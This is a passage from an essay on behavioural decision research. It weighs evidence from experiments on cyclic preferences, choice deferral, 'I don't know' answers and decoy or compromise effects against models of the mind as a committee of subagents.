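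One participant in the experiment by Regenwetter and colleagues may be an exception. This participant picked the $25.20 gamble over the $23.80 one 80% of the time, $26.60 over $25.20 85% of the time, and $28.00 over $26.60 90% of the time, yet picked $23.80 over $28.00 80% of the time. All four choices occurred together in 12 of the 20 rounds. If the participant had drawn an ordering independently for each choice from a mixture of consistent orderings, that pattern would be expected in at most 32% of rounds, so 12 or more out of 20 would be very unlikely. Birnbaum warns that the result could still be luck, because there were five ways to pick four gambles from the set.

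Birnbaum doubts Tversky's explanation, that people compare gambles one feature at a time and ignore small differences, even for people like this one. If it were right, a feature that is identical in both gambles should not affect the choice. But 95% of participants preferred a gamble paying $4.25 or $3.25 to one paying $7.25 or $1.25 when the chance of the higher amount was 5% in both, and only 7% did when it was 95%. Birnbaum thinks people combine prizes with chances, and that any real cycles come from an illusion in which two slightly different pie charts look the same.

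An experimenter could test this by printing the exact chance of winning beside each chart. The printed numbers should eliminate cycles that come from misread charts, but not those that come from a majority vote among subagents.

### Response times

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues disagree that circular preferences are rare. They start from the well-established findings that people make more errors and take longer to choose when two options are close in value. Slow choices are therefore more likely to be errors than fast ones. If cycles came mainly from errors, they should usually include some slow choices.

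Their test checks whether, for every possible deadline, a person picked x more often than y among the choices she made by then. If she did, they conclude that she prefers x on balance, whatever the distribution of her errors. They call a cycle genuine when the test shows that she prefers x to y, y to z and z to x.

They applied the test to two existing data sets. Davis-Stober, Brown and Cavagnaro had 60 people choose one lottery from each of 20 pairs, 48 times per pair, and displayed the lotteries as pie charts in some sessions and as bars in others. Kalenscher and colleagues had 30 people in a brain scanner choose one lottery from each of ten pairs, 20 times per pair. Those lotteries ranged from a 29% chance of $500 to a 41% chance of $400.

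Two people from the scanner study illustrate the test. One chose the $500 lottery over the $475 one 55% of the time, $475 over $450 80% of the time, and $450 over $500 60% of the time. The timing of the last pair was inconclusive, so Alós-Ferrer and colleagues did not count the cycle as genuine. The other person chose $400 over $425 65% of the time, $425 over $450 90% of the time, and $450 over $400 60% of the time. All three pairs passed the timing test, so the researchers counted this cycle as genuine. The triangle inequality classifies the two cycles the same way, with sums of 0.95 and 1.15.

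| Data set | Possible cycles that timing could settle | Genuine cycles among these |
|---|---|---|
| 60 people, pies and bars | 21% | 19% |
| 30 people, in a scanner | 54% | 14% |

These figures are averages across participants, and they count sets of choices, whereas Birnbaum and Gutierrez's 1% counts people. They also depend on small numbers of choices. The second person chose $450 over $400 only 12 times out of 20, and someone tossing a fair coin would pick $450 at least that often a quarter of the time.

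Alós-Ferrer and colleagues claim that no combination of consistent preferences and noise can explain the cycles they count as genuine, even if the person's ordering changes from one choice to the next. Whether this holds for subagents who take turns depends on how strength of preference affects speed. Suppose the pizza eater's subagents each value their first, second and third toppings at 2, 1 and 0. The pepperoni and anchovy fans both prefer pepperoni to mushroom by 1 point, while the mushroom fan prefers mushroom by 2. If stronger preferences produce faster choices, the diner should pick mushroom less often than pepperoni but more quickly. The same holds for the other two pairs, so her timings would not pass the test on all three.

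If all three subagents took equally long over every pair, however, the diner would more often pick the topping that most of them prefer, whatever the deadline. The test would wrongly report a genuine cycle, even though each subagent is consistent. It could make the same mistake if some subagents were slower than others for reasons unrelated to how strong their preferences are. There is extensive evidence that easy choices are faster, but a theorist who believes the mind has a quick, impulsive part and a slow, deliberate one would not expect speed to be related to strength of preference in the same way for both.

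The most common cycles in these data also run in the opposite direction to Tversky's. People repeatedly accepted a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance of winning, then gave up a large part of that chance to get the larger prize back. Someone who overlooks small differences in prizes would choose this way, so even if the cycles are genuine, they do not favour subagents over bounded rationality. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* is a working paper that Lancaster University's repository lists as not refereed.

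### How long a preference lasts

If each subagent stays in charge for a while, choices made close together in time should be more alike than choices made far apart. Birnbaum tested this with Regenwetter and colleagues' data from 18 students, comparing each round of choices with every other round. For 15 of the 18, rounds further apart tended to agree less, with a median correlation of −0.58 between distance and agreement. So many negative correlations would be very unlikely if preferences did not change over time.

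This is evidence against a fixed ordering with a constant error rate. It is also evidence against subagents who take over at random for each choice in fixed proportions, because their choices should be equally similar however far apart they are in the experiment. Regenwetter and colleagues had placed other gambles between repetitions to make the answers independent, but Birnbaum's result suggests that the answers were still dependent.

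A single ordering could still explain a decline in agreement if students made fewer errors with practice. Suppose a student's error rate fell steadily from 30% in the first round to 10% in the last. Neighbouring rounds would agree on about 69% of choices on average, and the first and last rounds on 66%.

People become more consistent with practice. In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) had 308 people in Britain and Germany choose from each of 15 menus of lotteries five times. Nine of the menus were pairs. Participants received no feedback and could postpone a choice for a small expected cost. In the last round, 57.5% made choices that fitted a single strict ranking, nearly twice as many as in the first, and they also decided faster. Everyone saw the menus in the same order in the first and last rounds, so a change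 in order cannot explain the improvement.

Subagents who take turns in fixed proportions would not become more consistent in this way. Subagents who bargain might, since the participants knew that they faced a long series of related choices. But the participants who learned to choose consistently also scored higher on tests of cognitive ability, such as verbal reasoning. This is easier to explain if a single agent is working out what she wants than if conflicting motives are reaching a deal, although a better reasoner might also keep track of a deal more easily.

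Some of the remaining variation may reflect indifference, and some may be deliberate. Dohmen and Gerasimou treated all the lotteries a person ever picked from a given menu as equally good to that person, then checked whether the resulting preferences were consistent across menus. About a quarter of participants passed this check over all 75 decisions, and about half of those who passed had at least one tie between different lotteries.

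The most striking changes appeared in another experiment, in which Birnbaum and Jeffrey Bahra separated blocks by at least 75 other choices. A few participants followed one ordering perfectly through at least two repetitions of 20 choices, and later followed its reverse perfectly through at least two more. If they had kept one ordering and made errors at a constant rate, the chance of 40 answers in one direction and 40 in the other would be less than one in a trillion trillion. These participants must have changed their criterion for choosing, and neither practice nor indifference explains that change.

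Birnbaum shows that a single agent can reverse her entire ordering of Tversky's gambles if the way she weighs probabilities gradually changes, so a complete reversal doesn't require more than one subagent. In his example, one adjustable number, γ, controls how strongly the chance of winning affects a gamble's value. At γ = 0.7, she ranks the gambles from the best chance of winning to the worst. As γ falls, her ordering becomes mixed, and at 0.4 she ranks them from the largest prize to the smallest.

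How a person moves between the two orderings could help distinguish gradual drift from a change of subagent. If her preferences drift gradually, as in Birnbaum's account, she should pass through intermediate orderings, and her first and last rounds should differ the most. If two subagents with opposite orderings alternate, she should jump straight from one ordering to the other and later jump back.

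The agreement between her choices should also level off as the gap between them grows. Suppose each subagent is in charge half the time, and control has a 1 in 20 chance of switching after each choice. Ignoring errors, two answers to the same question will agree about 67% of the time if they are 10 choices apart, and about 50% of the time at 50 or more. If her preferences instead drift one way from an ordering to its reverse, agreement keeps falling until the first and last answers never match.

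An experimenter could use a person's sequence of answers to estimate when her preference ordering changed and whether an earlier one returned. Repeated jumps between the same two orderings would be hard to explain as learning or drift. But a single agent whose mood or attention switches between two states could also produce them, so the experimenter would need to find out what triggers the jumps.

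## Experiments that let people decline to choose

Most experiments that repeatedly offer the same pairs of options make people pick one every time, so a preference gap can look like any other inconsistency. Some experiments instead let people keep what they have, put the choice off or leave it to chance. The model of the mind as a committee of subagents with vetoes predicts that people will decline to choose on exactly the pairs where their motives disagree. It also predicts that adding a small bonus to one option won't change their minds, although it would if they were indifferent.

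### Deferral and status quo bias

*Choice under Conflict* (Tversky and Shafir, 1992) reports several studies in which people became more likely to defer the choice, look for more options or take the default after the researchers added an option or improved one. The psychologists Eldar Shafir, Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky illustrated such findings with a story about Thomas Schelling, the economist who described people as collections of "values centers". Schelling found two attractive encyclopedias in a bookshop and bought neither, though he would happily have bought either if it had been the only one there.

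Someone who values each option separately and takes the best should not behave like this. If she would rather have the first encyclopedia than wait, seeing a second one should not make her wait, though she might if finding two good encyclopedias in one shop leads her to think there are others worth looking at.

A veto committee does not by itself explain why Schelling bought neither encyclopedia. Suppose one of his subagents prefers the more scholarly encyclopedia and another the better illustrated one, but both would rather own either than neither. Neither subagent would then veto buying the scholarly one. A theorist has to add that the subagents must agree on the best option, or that each holds out for its favourite.

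In 1988 the economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser studied status quo bias with questionnaires. People chose an investment more often if they had read that their inherited money was already in it. This result is closer to what a veto committee model predicts, because there is an existing investment to keep and switching might satisfy one motive at the expense of another. But people might also keep an investment to save effort, or because they assume whoever chose it had a good reason.

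Two models published in 2005 derive status quo bias from preference gaps. In the model by Yusufcan Masatlioglu and Efe Ok, a person who doesn't already have an option weighs all her criteria together. If she does have one, she gives it up only for an option that is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Suppose law scores 8 for pay and 3 for enjoyment, music scores 3 and 9, and she simply adds the scores. Starting out, she picks music by 12 points to 11, but if she is already a lawyer, she stays one because music pays less. If a new legal job scored 10 and 3, she would choose it when starting out but turn it down if she were already a musician, because it is less enjoyable.

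Michael Mandler's model separates a person's tastes, which may leave some options unranked, from the choices she has to make even between those options. Suppose she prefers a better-paid legal job to an ordinary one but cannot rank either against a career in music. If someone makes her choose, she might pick music over the better-paid job and the ordinary job over music. These choices form a cycle with her preference for the better-paid job. If she started in that job and made both swaps, she would end up in the ordinary one, which she likes less. She can avoid this by keeping what she has whenever she can't rank it against the alternative.

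When people have no existing option to keep, Masatlioglu and Ok's model implies that they choose consistently, whereas Mandler's allows their forced choices to form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A.

### Paying to put off a choice

*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) compared forced and optional choices in two experiments with headsets. The five headsets cost about the same but differed in ways that were hard to compare. For example, the only wireless one came from a little-known brand. Participants saw all 26 possible menus of two to five headsets. One group had to pick a headset from every menu, while the other could also answer "I'm not choosing now".

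At the end, everyone had to choose from one randomly selected menu, and one person in four won the headset they chose. In the second experiment, winners who had deferred on that menu paid 50 pence, and winners who had picked a headset and now wanted a different one paid £6.

Of the people who could defer, 35% did so at least once, and those people deferred on nearly half of the menus. Among people who had to choose, 57% made choices without reversals or cycles, compared with 71% of those who could defer. Mandler's model suggests a difference in this direction, but people who make fewer choices also have fewer chances to be inconsistent. Costa-Gomes and colleagues corrected for this with Selten's measure. A single consistent ranking then scored 0.57 in the group that had to choose and 0.61 in the group that could defer, so the correction removed most of the difference. Another experiment,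 with pairs of lotteries, found no significant overall difference in consistency.

The pattern of deferrals is more informative. One participant picked headset v from a menu of v, w and y, and headset z from a menu of z, w and y, but deferred when choosing between v and z and when all four were available. This fits a rule of choosing only when one option beats all the others on the menu. Of the people who deferred, 81% gave answers that this rule described better than a complete ranking did, and 30% gave answers that fitted it perfectly. But the comparison is a weak test, because someone with a complete ranking always knows her favourite and would never pay to defer.

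Some people deferred for reasons that had nothing to do with comparing headsets. In the first experiment, 58 people deferred when the menu had only one headset, and the researchers excluded them from the main analysis. Participants in that experiment knew they could try the headphones before their final choice, so some may have deferred out of curiosity. Each deferral in the second experiment also cost only about half a penny on average, because one menu in 26 counted and one person in four won.

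A person who defers a choice may be unable to compare the options or may like them equally. To distinguish the two, Gerasimou (2026), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, let participants select several options from a menu and, in one treatment, also postpone the choice at a small expected cost. Someone who likes two options equally can select both, and someone who cannot compare them can postpone. Across 50 decisions, a complete ranking, with ties allowed, best explained 33% of participants, and a model in which some options cannot be compared best explained 22%. No model explained the remaining 45% well.

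### Answering "I don't know"

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) had 639 people online compare gambles that depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $11 if the word was a verb and $9 if not, while another paid $2 or $14. Participants could say they preferred one of the gambles, ranked them "exactly the same" or didn't know how they ranked them.

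An algorithm used participants' answers to estimate their tastes and then picked a gamble for each of them in a question they had not seen. It ignored every "I don't know", so participants had a reason to give that answer when a guess might distort the estimate. Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that someone with unusual beliefs about the algorithm might still try to manipulate it.

39% of participants reported a gap at least once, but gaps made up only about 3% of all answers. These participants seemed to distinguish gaps from ties. When the two gambles were identical, 93% ranked them the same and fewer than 1% answered that they didn't know. Payoffs also differed more between gambles where participants reported a gap than between gambles they ranked equally. That makes sense if gaps arise when people have to give up a lot in one respect to gain a lot in another.

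The same participants also compared every pair without the option to report a tie or a gap. They reversed 14% of the clear preferences they had stated, and 95% of participants reversed at least one. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that these reversals reveal gaps people are unaware of, which would bring the share of participants with gaps to 98%.

That figure is weak evidence, because ordinary errors would produce almost the same result. Each person stated about 44 clear preferences. If each preference had an independent 7% chance of being reversed, half the rate that Nielsen and Rigotti observed, 96% of people would still reverse at least one. People also reversed their preferences most often on the pairs where others reported gaps (correlations of 0.83 and 0.80 for the two sets of comparisons), which is more informative. Some pairs are evidently harder than others, but a Fechner model also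 predicts more errors on hard pairs.

Estimates of how many people have gaps in their preferences depend heavily on how an experiment lets them decline to choose. Nielsen and Rigotti review earlier experiments by Cohen and colleagues, by Cubitt and colleagues, and by Agranov and Ortoleva, which used other methods.

| Experiment | How people could decline | Share who did so |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Say "I do not know" and let the experimenter choose | About 10% |
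| Costa-Gomes and colleagues | Pay a small fee to defer | 35% |
| Nielsen and Rigotti | Leave the question out of the algorithm | 39% |
| Agranov and Ortoleva | Randomise over a range of similar questions | 50–75% |
| Cubitt and colleagues | Say they are unsure, then choose anyway | 87% |

The experiments used different goods and questions, so the table does not isolate the effect of the method. Still, people might say they are unsure when there is no penalty for saying so, yet be willing to choose. A subagent theory needs people to decline even when there is a penalty, because a veto that disappears as soon as declining is penalised explains very little.

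### Leaving the choice to chance

In experiments by Agranov and Ortoleva, people who answered the same question several times often gave different answers on purpose, and some paid a small amount to have a random device choose for them. This deliberate randomisation is hard to explain as error. A person with a gap in her preferences might toss a coin because she has no better way to decide, but someone who is indifferent, enjoys gambling or wants to spread her risks might do the same.

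Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl tried to separate these motives in 2019. Their participants could choose a lottery with known chances, bet on the colour of a ball from an urn whose mix of colours they didn't know, or let a random device decide between the two. According to Costa-Gomes and colleagues' summary, half the participants used the device more than once. In a later part of the study, half of those repeat users were never willing to pay a small amount for it, while about a third always were. Cettolin and Riedl took unwillingness to pay as a sign of a gap in preferences, and willingness as a sign of a taste for randomising.

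That reading assumes that someone with complete preferences who keeps choosing the device would pay something for it. *Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) reports an experiment that does not depend on this assumption.

### Betting on the larger of two shapes

Halevy and colleagues showed 218 students pairs of shapes and let them bet on which was larger, for a prize of 30 Canadian dollars. In each round the students answered three questions. They stated what chance of winning the prize in a lottery would be as good as betting on the left shape, then did the same for the right shape. Finally, they chose one of the two bets or a random mixture of them.

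The students could answer each of the first two questions with a range. Suppose a student answers "45% to 55%" for the left shape. The computer draws a lottery at random. She gets the lottery if the lottery's chance of winning is above 55%, and the bet if it is below 45%. If it falls within her range, a coin toss decides which she gets.

A student who maximises expected utility gives two single numbers that add up to 100%, and she has no reason to mix the bets unless both numbers are 50%. A student who dislikes unknown chances might want to spread her risks, so a range or a mixture is not enough to show a gap in her preferences. Halevy and colleagues therefore considered a broad class of complete preferences, which they call convex. The main requirement is that if two options are each at least as good as a third, a mixture of the two is also at least as good as the third.

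Even this broad class excludes a student who answers "45% to 55%" for both shapes. The argument runs as follows:

1. At a lottery with a 55% chance, her answer gives her a coin toss between the lottery and the left bet. She could have asked for the lottery itself. If her preferences are complete, she must find the coin toss at least as good.
2. For the same reason, she must find a coin toss between the lottery and the right bet at least as good as the lottery.
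3. If her preferences are also convex, an even mixture of the two coin tosses must be at least as good as the lottery.
4. This mixture gives her the lottery half the time and each bet a quarter of the time. Exactly one of the bets wins, so her overall chance is ½ × 55% + ¼ × 100% = 52.5%.

She would therefore have to find a 52.5% chance of the prize at least as good as a 55% chance, which makes no sense if she wants to win. The argument fails at the first step if there is a gap in her preferences. She may then toss a coin between two options because she can't rank them, without judging the coin toss to be as good as either.

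The students' answers fitted ordinary expected utility in 53% of rounds. They gave at least one range in 41% of rounds, and 43% of those, or about one in six of all rounds, fitted no complete and convex preference. Most students' answers fitted expected utility in some rounds, but 73% of students had at least one round that fitted no complete and convex preference. Misunderstanding does not seem to be the main reason, because the figure was still 63% among students who got at least four of five quiz questions right on the first try.

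A model with gaps did well where the complete models failed. If a student thinks the left shape's chance of being larger lies between 40% and 70%, the right shape's chance must lie between 30% and 60%. These four numbers average 50%, as they would for any range. In about half the rounds with a range, the students' average was between 49% and 51%. Halevy and colleagues caution that they did not design the experiment to test this model.

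Limited reasoning may still contribute to the ranges. A student who thought through all the possible lotteries would name the midpoint of her range instead, because that gives her a slightly better chance of winning. For a range of 45% to 55%, the improvement is worth about 4 cents if the computer selects that question for payment.

### Conflicting motives and uncertain beliefs

The students betting on the shapes all wanted only to win the money. Their gaps came from uncertainty about which shape was larger rather than conflicting motives. Preference gaps are therefore not evidence of subagents unless a researcher can also show that motives conflict.

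Nielsen and Rigotti's results suggest that gaps come from tastes more than beliefs. Of the people who were unsure how likely a verb was, 43% reported at least one gap, but so did 36% of those who were sure. In a version with known probabilities, 37% did, and their gaps seem to reflect uncertainty about how much risk to take. This uncertainty fits the committee model for gambles if it is attributed to a cautious subagent and a bold one, but it fits equally well with a single person who has never worked out how much risk she likes.

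Difficulty alone can also create gaps. Nielsen and Rigotti gave 200 other people some comparisons with hidden payoffs, including payoffs written as formulas with unknown quantities. In this version, 76% of participants reported at least one gap. About half answered "I don't know" to the formulas, though nothing suggests that the formulas gave them new motives.

The economist Amartya Sen called gaps in preferences "tentative" if they come from limited information and "assertive" if they come from unresolved conflicts of values. Subagent models assume the assertive kind. None of these experiments varies the conflict between motives while holding the difficulty of the choice fixed. The closest is a comparison in the experiment on shapes, where Halevy and colleagues showed the same students a pair of squares and a pair of rectangles with almost identical areas.

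| | Squares | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Correct bets | 58% | 55% |
| Gave 50% for both shapes | 50% | 18% |
| Gave at least one range | 32% | 54% |
| Answers that fit no complete and convex preference | 19% | 28% |
| Median response time | 39 seconds | 48 seconds |

The students identified the larger shape about equally often in both pairs, but they gave more ranges for the rectangles. Squares can be compared by one length, whereas comparing rectangles requires weighing a difference in width against a difference in height. Having to trade off two features therefore produced more gaps, even though both features served the same goal. A food experiment that sets taste against health also adds a feature to trade off, and could produce more gaps for that reason alone.

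The same rectangles could be used to test for conflicting motives. Suppose simpler choices show that a woman values a dollar for charity as much as 60 cents for herself. In one condition, each centimetre of width would pay her a dollar and each centimetre of height would pay her 60 cents. In the other, width would pay her the same, but each centimetre of height would pay the charity a dollar. The lengths and their relative weights would be the same in both conditions, so more gaps in the charity condition would suggest that conflicting motives matter. Uncertainty about her own exchange rate could also cause gaps, so a researcher would need to measure that uncertainty.

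### Other reasons to decline

Students in Halevy and colleagues' experiment spent a median of 40 seconds adjusting their answers when these fitted no complete and convex preference, and 35 seconds otherwise. If people gave ranges to avoid the effort of thinking, they should have been quicker in the first case. Every round lasted at least 45 seconds, so students could not finish early by avoiding the hard part of the task.

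Regret also explains the ranges poorly. A student might give a range to keep her greatest possible regret small, but 73% of the ranges violated the conditions that Halevy and colleagues derived from a standard model of this motive.

The cost of changing one's mind is a stronger rival explanation for the headset experiments. In the second experiment, a winner paid 50 pence if she had deferred but £6 if she had chosen and then switched. Deferring was cheaper on average if she thought there was more than a 1 in 12 chance that she would later pay to switch. A single agent who likes to keep her options open could therefore defer without any conflict between parts.

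People may also defer because none of the options is good enough. In a conference poster, *Decide To Defer*, Su (2023) found that people deferred more when the options were similar, but that a low average value predicted deferral better than similarity did. This fits a single agent who chooses only when the options are above some threshold. It also suggests experimenters should keep the overall appeal of the options fixed when they vary how much the options conflict.

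In 2006, Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer used the bonus test in an experiment on flexibility. Participants could commit to a lottery or to a sum of money, each with a small bonus, or wait a week and then choose between the two without a bonus. Someone who knew which she preferred, or liked both equally, should have committed and taken the bonus. Danan and Ziegelmeyer interpreted waiting as a sign of a gap, although a person might also wait because she expects her tastes or circumstances to change.

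Urminsky and Kivetz propose that when people must sacrifice one goal for another, such as health for taste, their choice depends on whether they have any justification for the sacrifice, and hardly on how large that justification is. If so, adding a token bonus to one option could be enough to decide the choice, and a larger bonus would add little. In a Fechner model, each increase in the bonus should make the improved option more popular, up to a point, whereas a subagent's veto should hold against any bonus that the subagent doesn't value. Offering the same choice with bonuses of several sizes would therefore help to distinguish the three accounts.

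### Whether gaps close with time

Dhar (1997) found that people put off choosing more often when the options were similarly attractive, but that this effect shrank after they had practised putting a money value on the differences between options. This suggests that some gaps in people's preferences arise because a single agent hasn't finished thinking, although the exercise might also have given competing subagents a common scale for settling their disagreements.

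Having more time can make people more likely to put off a difficult choice. *The effect of time pressure on consumer choice deferral* reports five studies in which time pressure made people defer less when the conflict between options was high, but not when it was low. Time pressure also pushed people towards simpler rules that ignore trade-offs, so they may have deferred less because they overlooked the conflict rather than resolved it.

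In the headset experiments, people did not defer less as they worked through the 26 menus. Those who had to choose became more consistent, with the odds of an inconsistent choice falling by about 5% with each menu. Having to choose may teach people what they want in a way that deferring does not. Subagents who could bargain would also have had a reason to stop deferring, since they could have saved the fee by letting each decide half of the menus. The steady rate of deferral is only slight evidence against such a bargain, because it would have saved about half a penny each time.

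## Experiments that add a third option

When a shop that sells two bikes adds a third, the new bike can change how the first two sell relative to each other. Psychologists and marketing researchers have studied such changes for decades, mostly with options that trade off two attributes. The bikes below have scores for quality and price, and a higher price score means a cheaper bike.

| Bike | Quality | Price | How it compares |
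|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | Better than B but more expensive |
| B | 4 | 6 | Cheaper than A but worse |
| S | 6 | 4 | The same as A in another colour |
| D | 5 | 2 | Worse than A on both attributes, but better than B on quality |
| C | 8 | 2 | Better than A but more expensive still |

Suppose A and B sell equally well on their own. Researchers have described three "context effects" of adding another bike:

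- In the similarity effect, which Amos Tversky described in 1972, S takes more buyers from A than from B.
- In the attraction or decoy effect, which Joel Huber and colleagues reported in 1982, D makes A more popular relative to B.
- In the compromise effect, which Itamar Simonson reported in 1989, C turns A into the middle option and makes it more popular relative to B.

### Why taking turns cannot produce an attraction effect

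The simplest subagent model divides the buyer into a part that cares about quality and a part that cares about price. She attends to quality or price with equal probability and chooses on that attribute alone. With only A and B on sale, she buys each half the time. If the shop adds S, she still buys B whenever she attends to price, but when she attends to quality she picks A or S with equal probability. She now buys B 50% of the time and A and S 25% each, which is a similarity effect.

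The model fails to predict the other two effects. When D is added, the quality subagent still picks A and the price subagent still picks B, so her choices don't change. When C is added, the quality subagent picks C and the price subagent picks B, so she never buys A, the compromise.

Changing the subagents' rankings or adding more subagents would not help. Any subagent that picks A from three bikes also picks A when only A and B are available. So if each subagent is in charge as often as before, A's share cannot rise when a third bike is added. The model therefore satisfies regularity, the condition that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing an existing one. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) notes that random utility models satisfy it too. These include the random preference model and a noise account that adds an independent error to the value of each bike.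 A real increase in A's share would count against all of these models.

Tversky's own model, elimination by aspects, lets a single choice depend on several attributes in turn. The buyer picks a desirable feature at random, with important features more likely to come up, and drops every bike that lacks it. She repeats this until one bike is left. If "light frame" comes up first, she drops B, and colour may decide between A and S. If "low price" comes up first, only B is left. This model also produces a similarity effect and obeys regularity.

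A defender of turn-taking could say that the decoy changes how often each part decides. If D draws attention to quality, so that the quality-minded part decides 60% of the time, A's share rises to 60%. Similarly, Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026) study a rule that rewards an option only for the attributes on which it ranks first. They prove in *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* that this rule can produce an attraction effect only if the decoy changes which attributes the person considers relevant. A theorist can test the turn-taking defence only by measuring attention separately from the choice.

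### How often A's own share rises

Many experiments report only the relative shares of A and B, which cannot refute turn-taking. Suppose adding D changes the shares from 50% each for A and B to 48% for A, 42% for B and 10% for D. Among people who buy A or B, A's share rises from 50% to 53%, but its share of all buyers falls to 48%, so regularity holds.

*Where are the context effects?* (Cai and Pleskac, 2023), a meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations, found that all three effects reliably changed relative shares, but that the attraction and compromise effects only weakly influenced absolute shares. An older meta-analysis, *Asymmetric Decoy Effects on Lower-Quality Versus Higher-Quality Brands*, found violations of regularity only when the decoy favoured the higher-quality brand. The case against turn-taking is therefore stronger for decoys near A than for decoys near B.

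If A's share rises when the third option is added, at least some people must violate regularity, because the group average cannot rise unless someone becomes more likely to buy A. The similarity effect does not by itself show that any individual is inconsistent, since a group split between people who always buy on quality and people who always buy on price would also produce it.

Recent experiments often leave out the choice between A and B alone and instead compare two sets of three, one with a decoy near A and one with a decoy near B. *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making* (Katsimpokis, Fontanesi and Rieskamp, 2022) shows that this design can still test regularity. If regularity holds, neither A's share in the first set nor B's share in the second can exceed what that option would get if only A and B were offered. Shares in that pair would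 add up to 100%, so A's share in the first set and B's share in the second can add up to at most 100%.

Katsimpokis and colleagues also found a flaw in a common measure of relative share. Suppose someone picks the favoured option 30 times and its rival 20 times in one set, then 10 and 15 times in the other. Pooling the choices gives the favoured options 40 out of 75, or 53%, which looks like a small effect. But the separate shares are 60% and 40%, which average 50%, or no effect. When the researchers averaged the shares from each set for five published studies with 738 participants, four showed an attraction effect, two a compromise effect and one a similarity effect.

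The attraction effect also depends on how experimenters describe the options. In 2014 Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin replaced descriptions of televisions such as "picture quality 5.5/10" with pictures of varying haziness, and the effect disappeared. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less* lists further failures to replicate it, including one by Yang and Lynn in the same year. Huber and colleagues replied that the effect occurs only if people notice that the decoy is worse. That is reasonable, but experimenters should then check whether people noticed before looking at what they chose.

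Spektor, Bhatia and Gluth's *The elusiveness of context effects in decision making* (2021) notes that other studies did find robust attraction effects without numbers, including one at an online diamond retailer. There is therefore strong evidence against turn-taking for some choices, especially between options with clearly stated attributes, but this does not refute it for all choices.

### Subagents that interact

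A committee whose members can veto a swap could produce an attraction effect if the buyer treats D as the bike she already has. Both members would accept A in exchange for D, but the quality-minded member would veto B. Efe Ok and colleagues published a similar model in 2011, in which a person chooses only among options that beat some reference point on every criterion. This model cannot produce the compromise effect, because A is worse than C on quality and worse than B on price.

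de Clippel and Eliaz model the choice as a bargain between two selves, each of which ranks the bikes on one attribute. Each self first names its favourite. If the favourites differ, each adds its second choice, and so on until the lists share a bike. With A and B alone, the selves agree only once both bikes are on both lists, which is a tie. The decoy breaks it:

| Bikes on sale | Quality-minded self | Price-minded self | Agreement |
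|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | A, then B | B, then A | A or B |
| A, B, D | A, then D | B, then A | A |
| A, B, C | C, then A | B, then A | A |

The same bargain therefore produces both the attraction and the compromise effect, while a points system produces only the attraction effect. If each self gives a bike one point for every bike it ranks lower, A beats B by 3 points to 2 when D is the third option, but A, B and C tie at 2 when C replaces D. Basu Mallik and colleagues get the same result with a rule that averages an option's ranks across attributes.

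Their two rules also make very different predictions about how often people buy nothing. In one example, the first attribute ranks three options x, y, z and gets attention 60% of the time, while the second ranks them y, x, z and gets attention 90% of the time. The person buys nothing 78% of the time if only first places count, even though both attributes rank z last, and 25% of the time if every rank counts.

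The bargaining model predicts the opposite of the similarity effect when the added option is a near-copy of an existing one. Suppose S is slightly better than A and slightly more expensive. The quality-minded self then lists S and A, the price-minded self lists B and A, and they settle on A, so adding S should make A more popular. De Clippel and Eliaz acknowledge that their model treats any option ranked between two others as a compromise, even if it is much closer to one of them.

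A sold-out decoy is another problem, because neither self can propose it. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* lists a documented anomaly in which a decoy that people can see but not choose still produces an attraction effect. De Clippel and Eliaz's model uses only the available options, though they say that relaxing this condition would let unaffordable options influence choices.

### Attention that switches during a choice

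In decision field theory, which Robert Roe, Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend extended to several options in 2001, attention moves back and forth between attributes before the person decides. It works in steps:

1. At each moment, she compares every bike with the average of the others on the attribute she is attending to.
2. She adds the difference to a running total for that bike. Older contributions gradually fade.
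3. Each bike's total pushes the other totals down, and it pushes similar bikes harder.
4. She buys the first bike whose total reaches a threshold.

The similarity effect occurs because her attention switches between quality and price. A and S both gain strength while she attends to quality, so they split the resulting choices, but only B gains strength while she attends to price.

The third step produces the attraction effect. D usually does worse than average, so its total becomes negative, and subtracting a fraction of that negative total from another bike's total raises it. If D's total is −10 and the link between A and D has a strength of 0.05, A gains 0.5. B is less similar to D, so its link to D might have a strength of only 0.01, which would give B a gain of 0.1.

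The compromise effect depends on A being close to both B and C. When A's total rises, it pushes both of their totals down, and when it falls, it lifts both. B and C therefore tend to be ahead at the same moments and split those wins, while A doesn't share its own.

Marius Usher and James McClelland's 2004 model also has switching attention and competing totals, but no total can fall below zero, so a losing decoy cannot raise the total of the option near it. They assumed instead that disadvantages weigh more than advantages. A simplified version counts each disadvantage double. Compared with B, A gains 2 for quality and loses 4 for price, for a net score of −2, and B also scores −2 against A. Compared with D, A gains 3 because it is better on both attributes, while B gains 4 for price and loses 2 for quality. A's total is then 1 and B's is 0. When C replaces D, A scores −4 and the two extremes,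 B and C, score −6 each. If advantages and disadvantages counted equally, A and B would tie whether the third option was D or C.

It is doubtful that the attributes in these models should be called subagents. A ranking by quality is consistent, so it meets the minimal definition. But in decision field theory, the competition is between the bikes' totals, and the attributes never respond to each other. While attention is elsewhere, an attribute has influence only through what it has already added to the totals. The bargaining model is the only one in which the parts themselves reach an agreement.

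Experiments on perception add to the doubt. In *Not Just for Consumers* (2013), Jennifer Trueblood and colleagues reported all three effects when people had to find the largest rectangle. The task can involve trading off width against height, but it would be strange to say that part of a person wants width. Researchers have also reported context effects in frogs, honeybees and slime mould.

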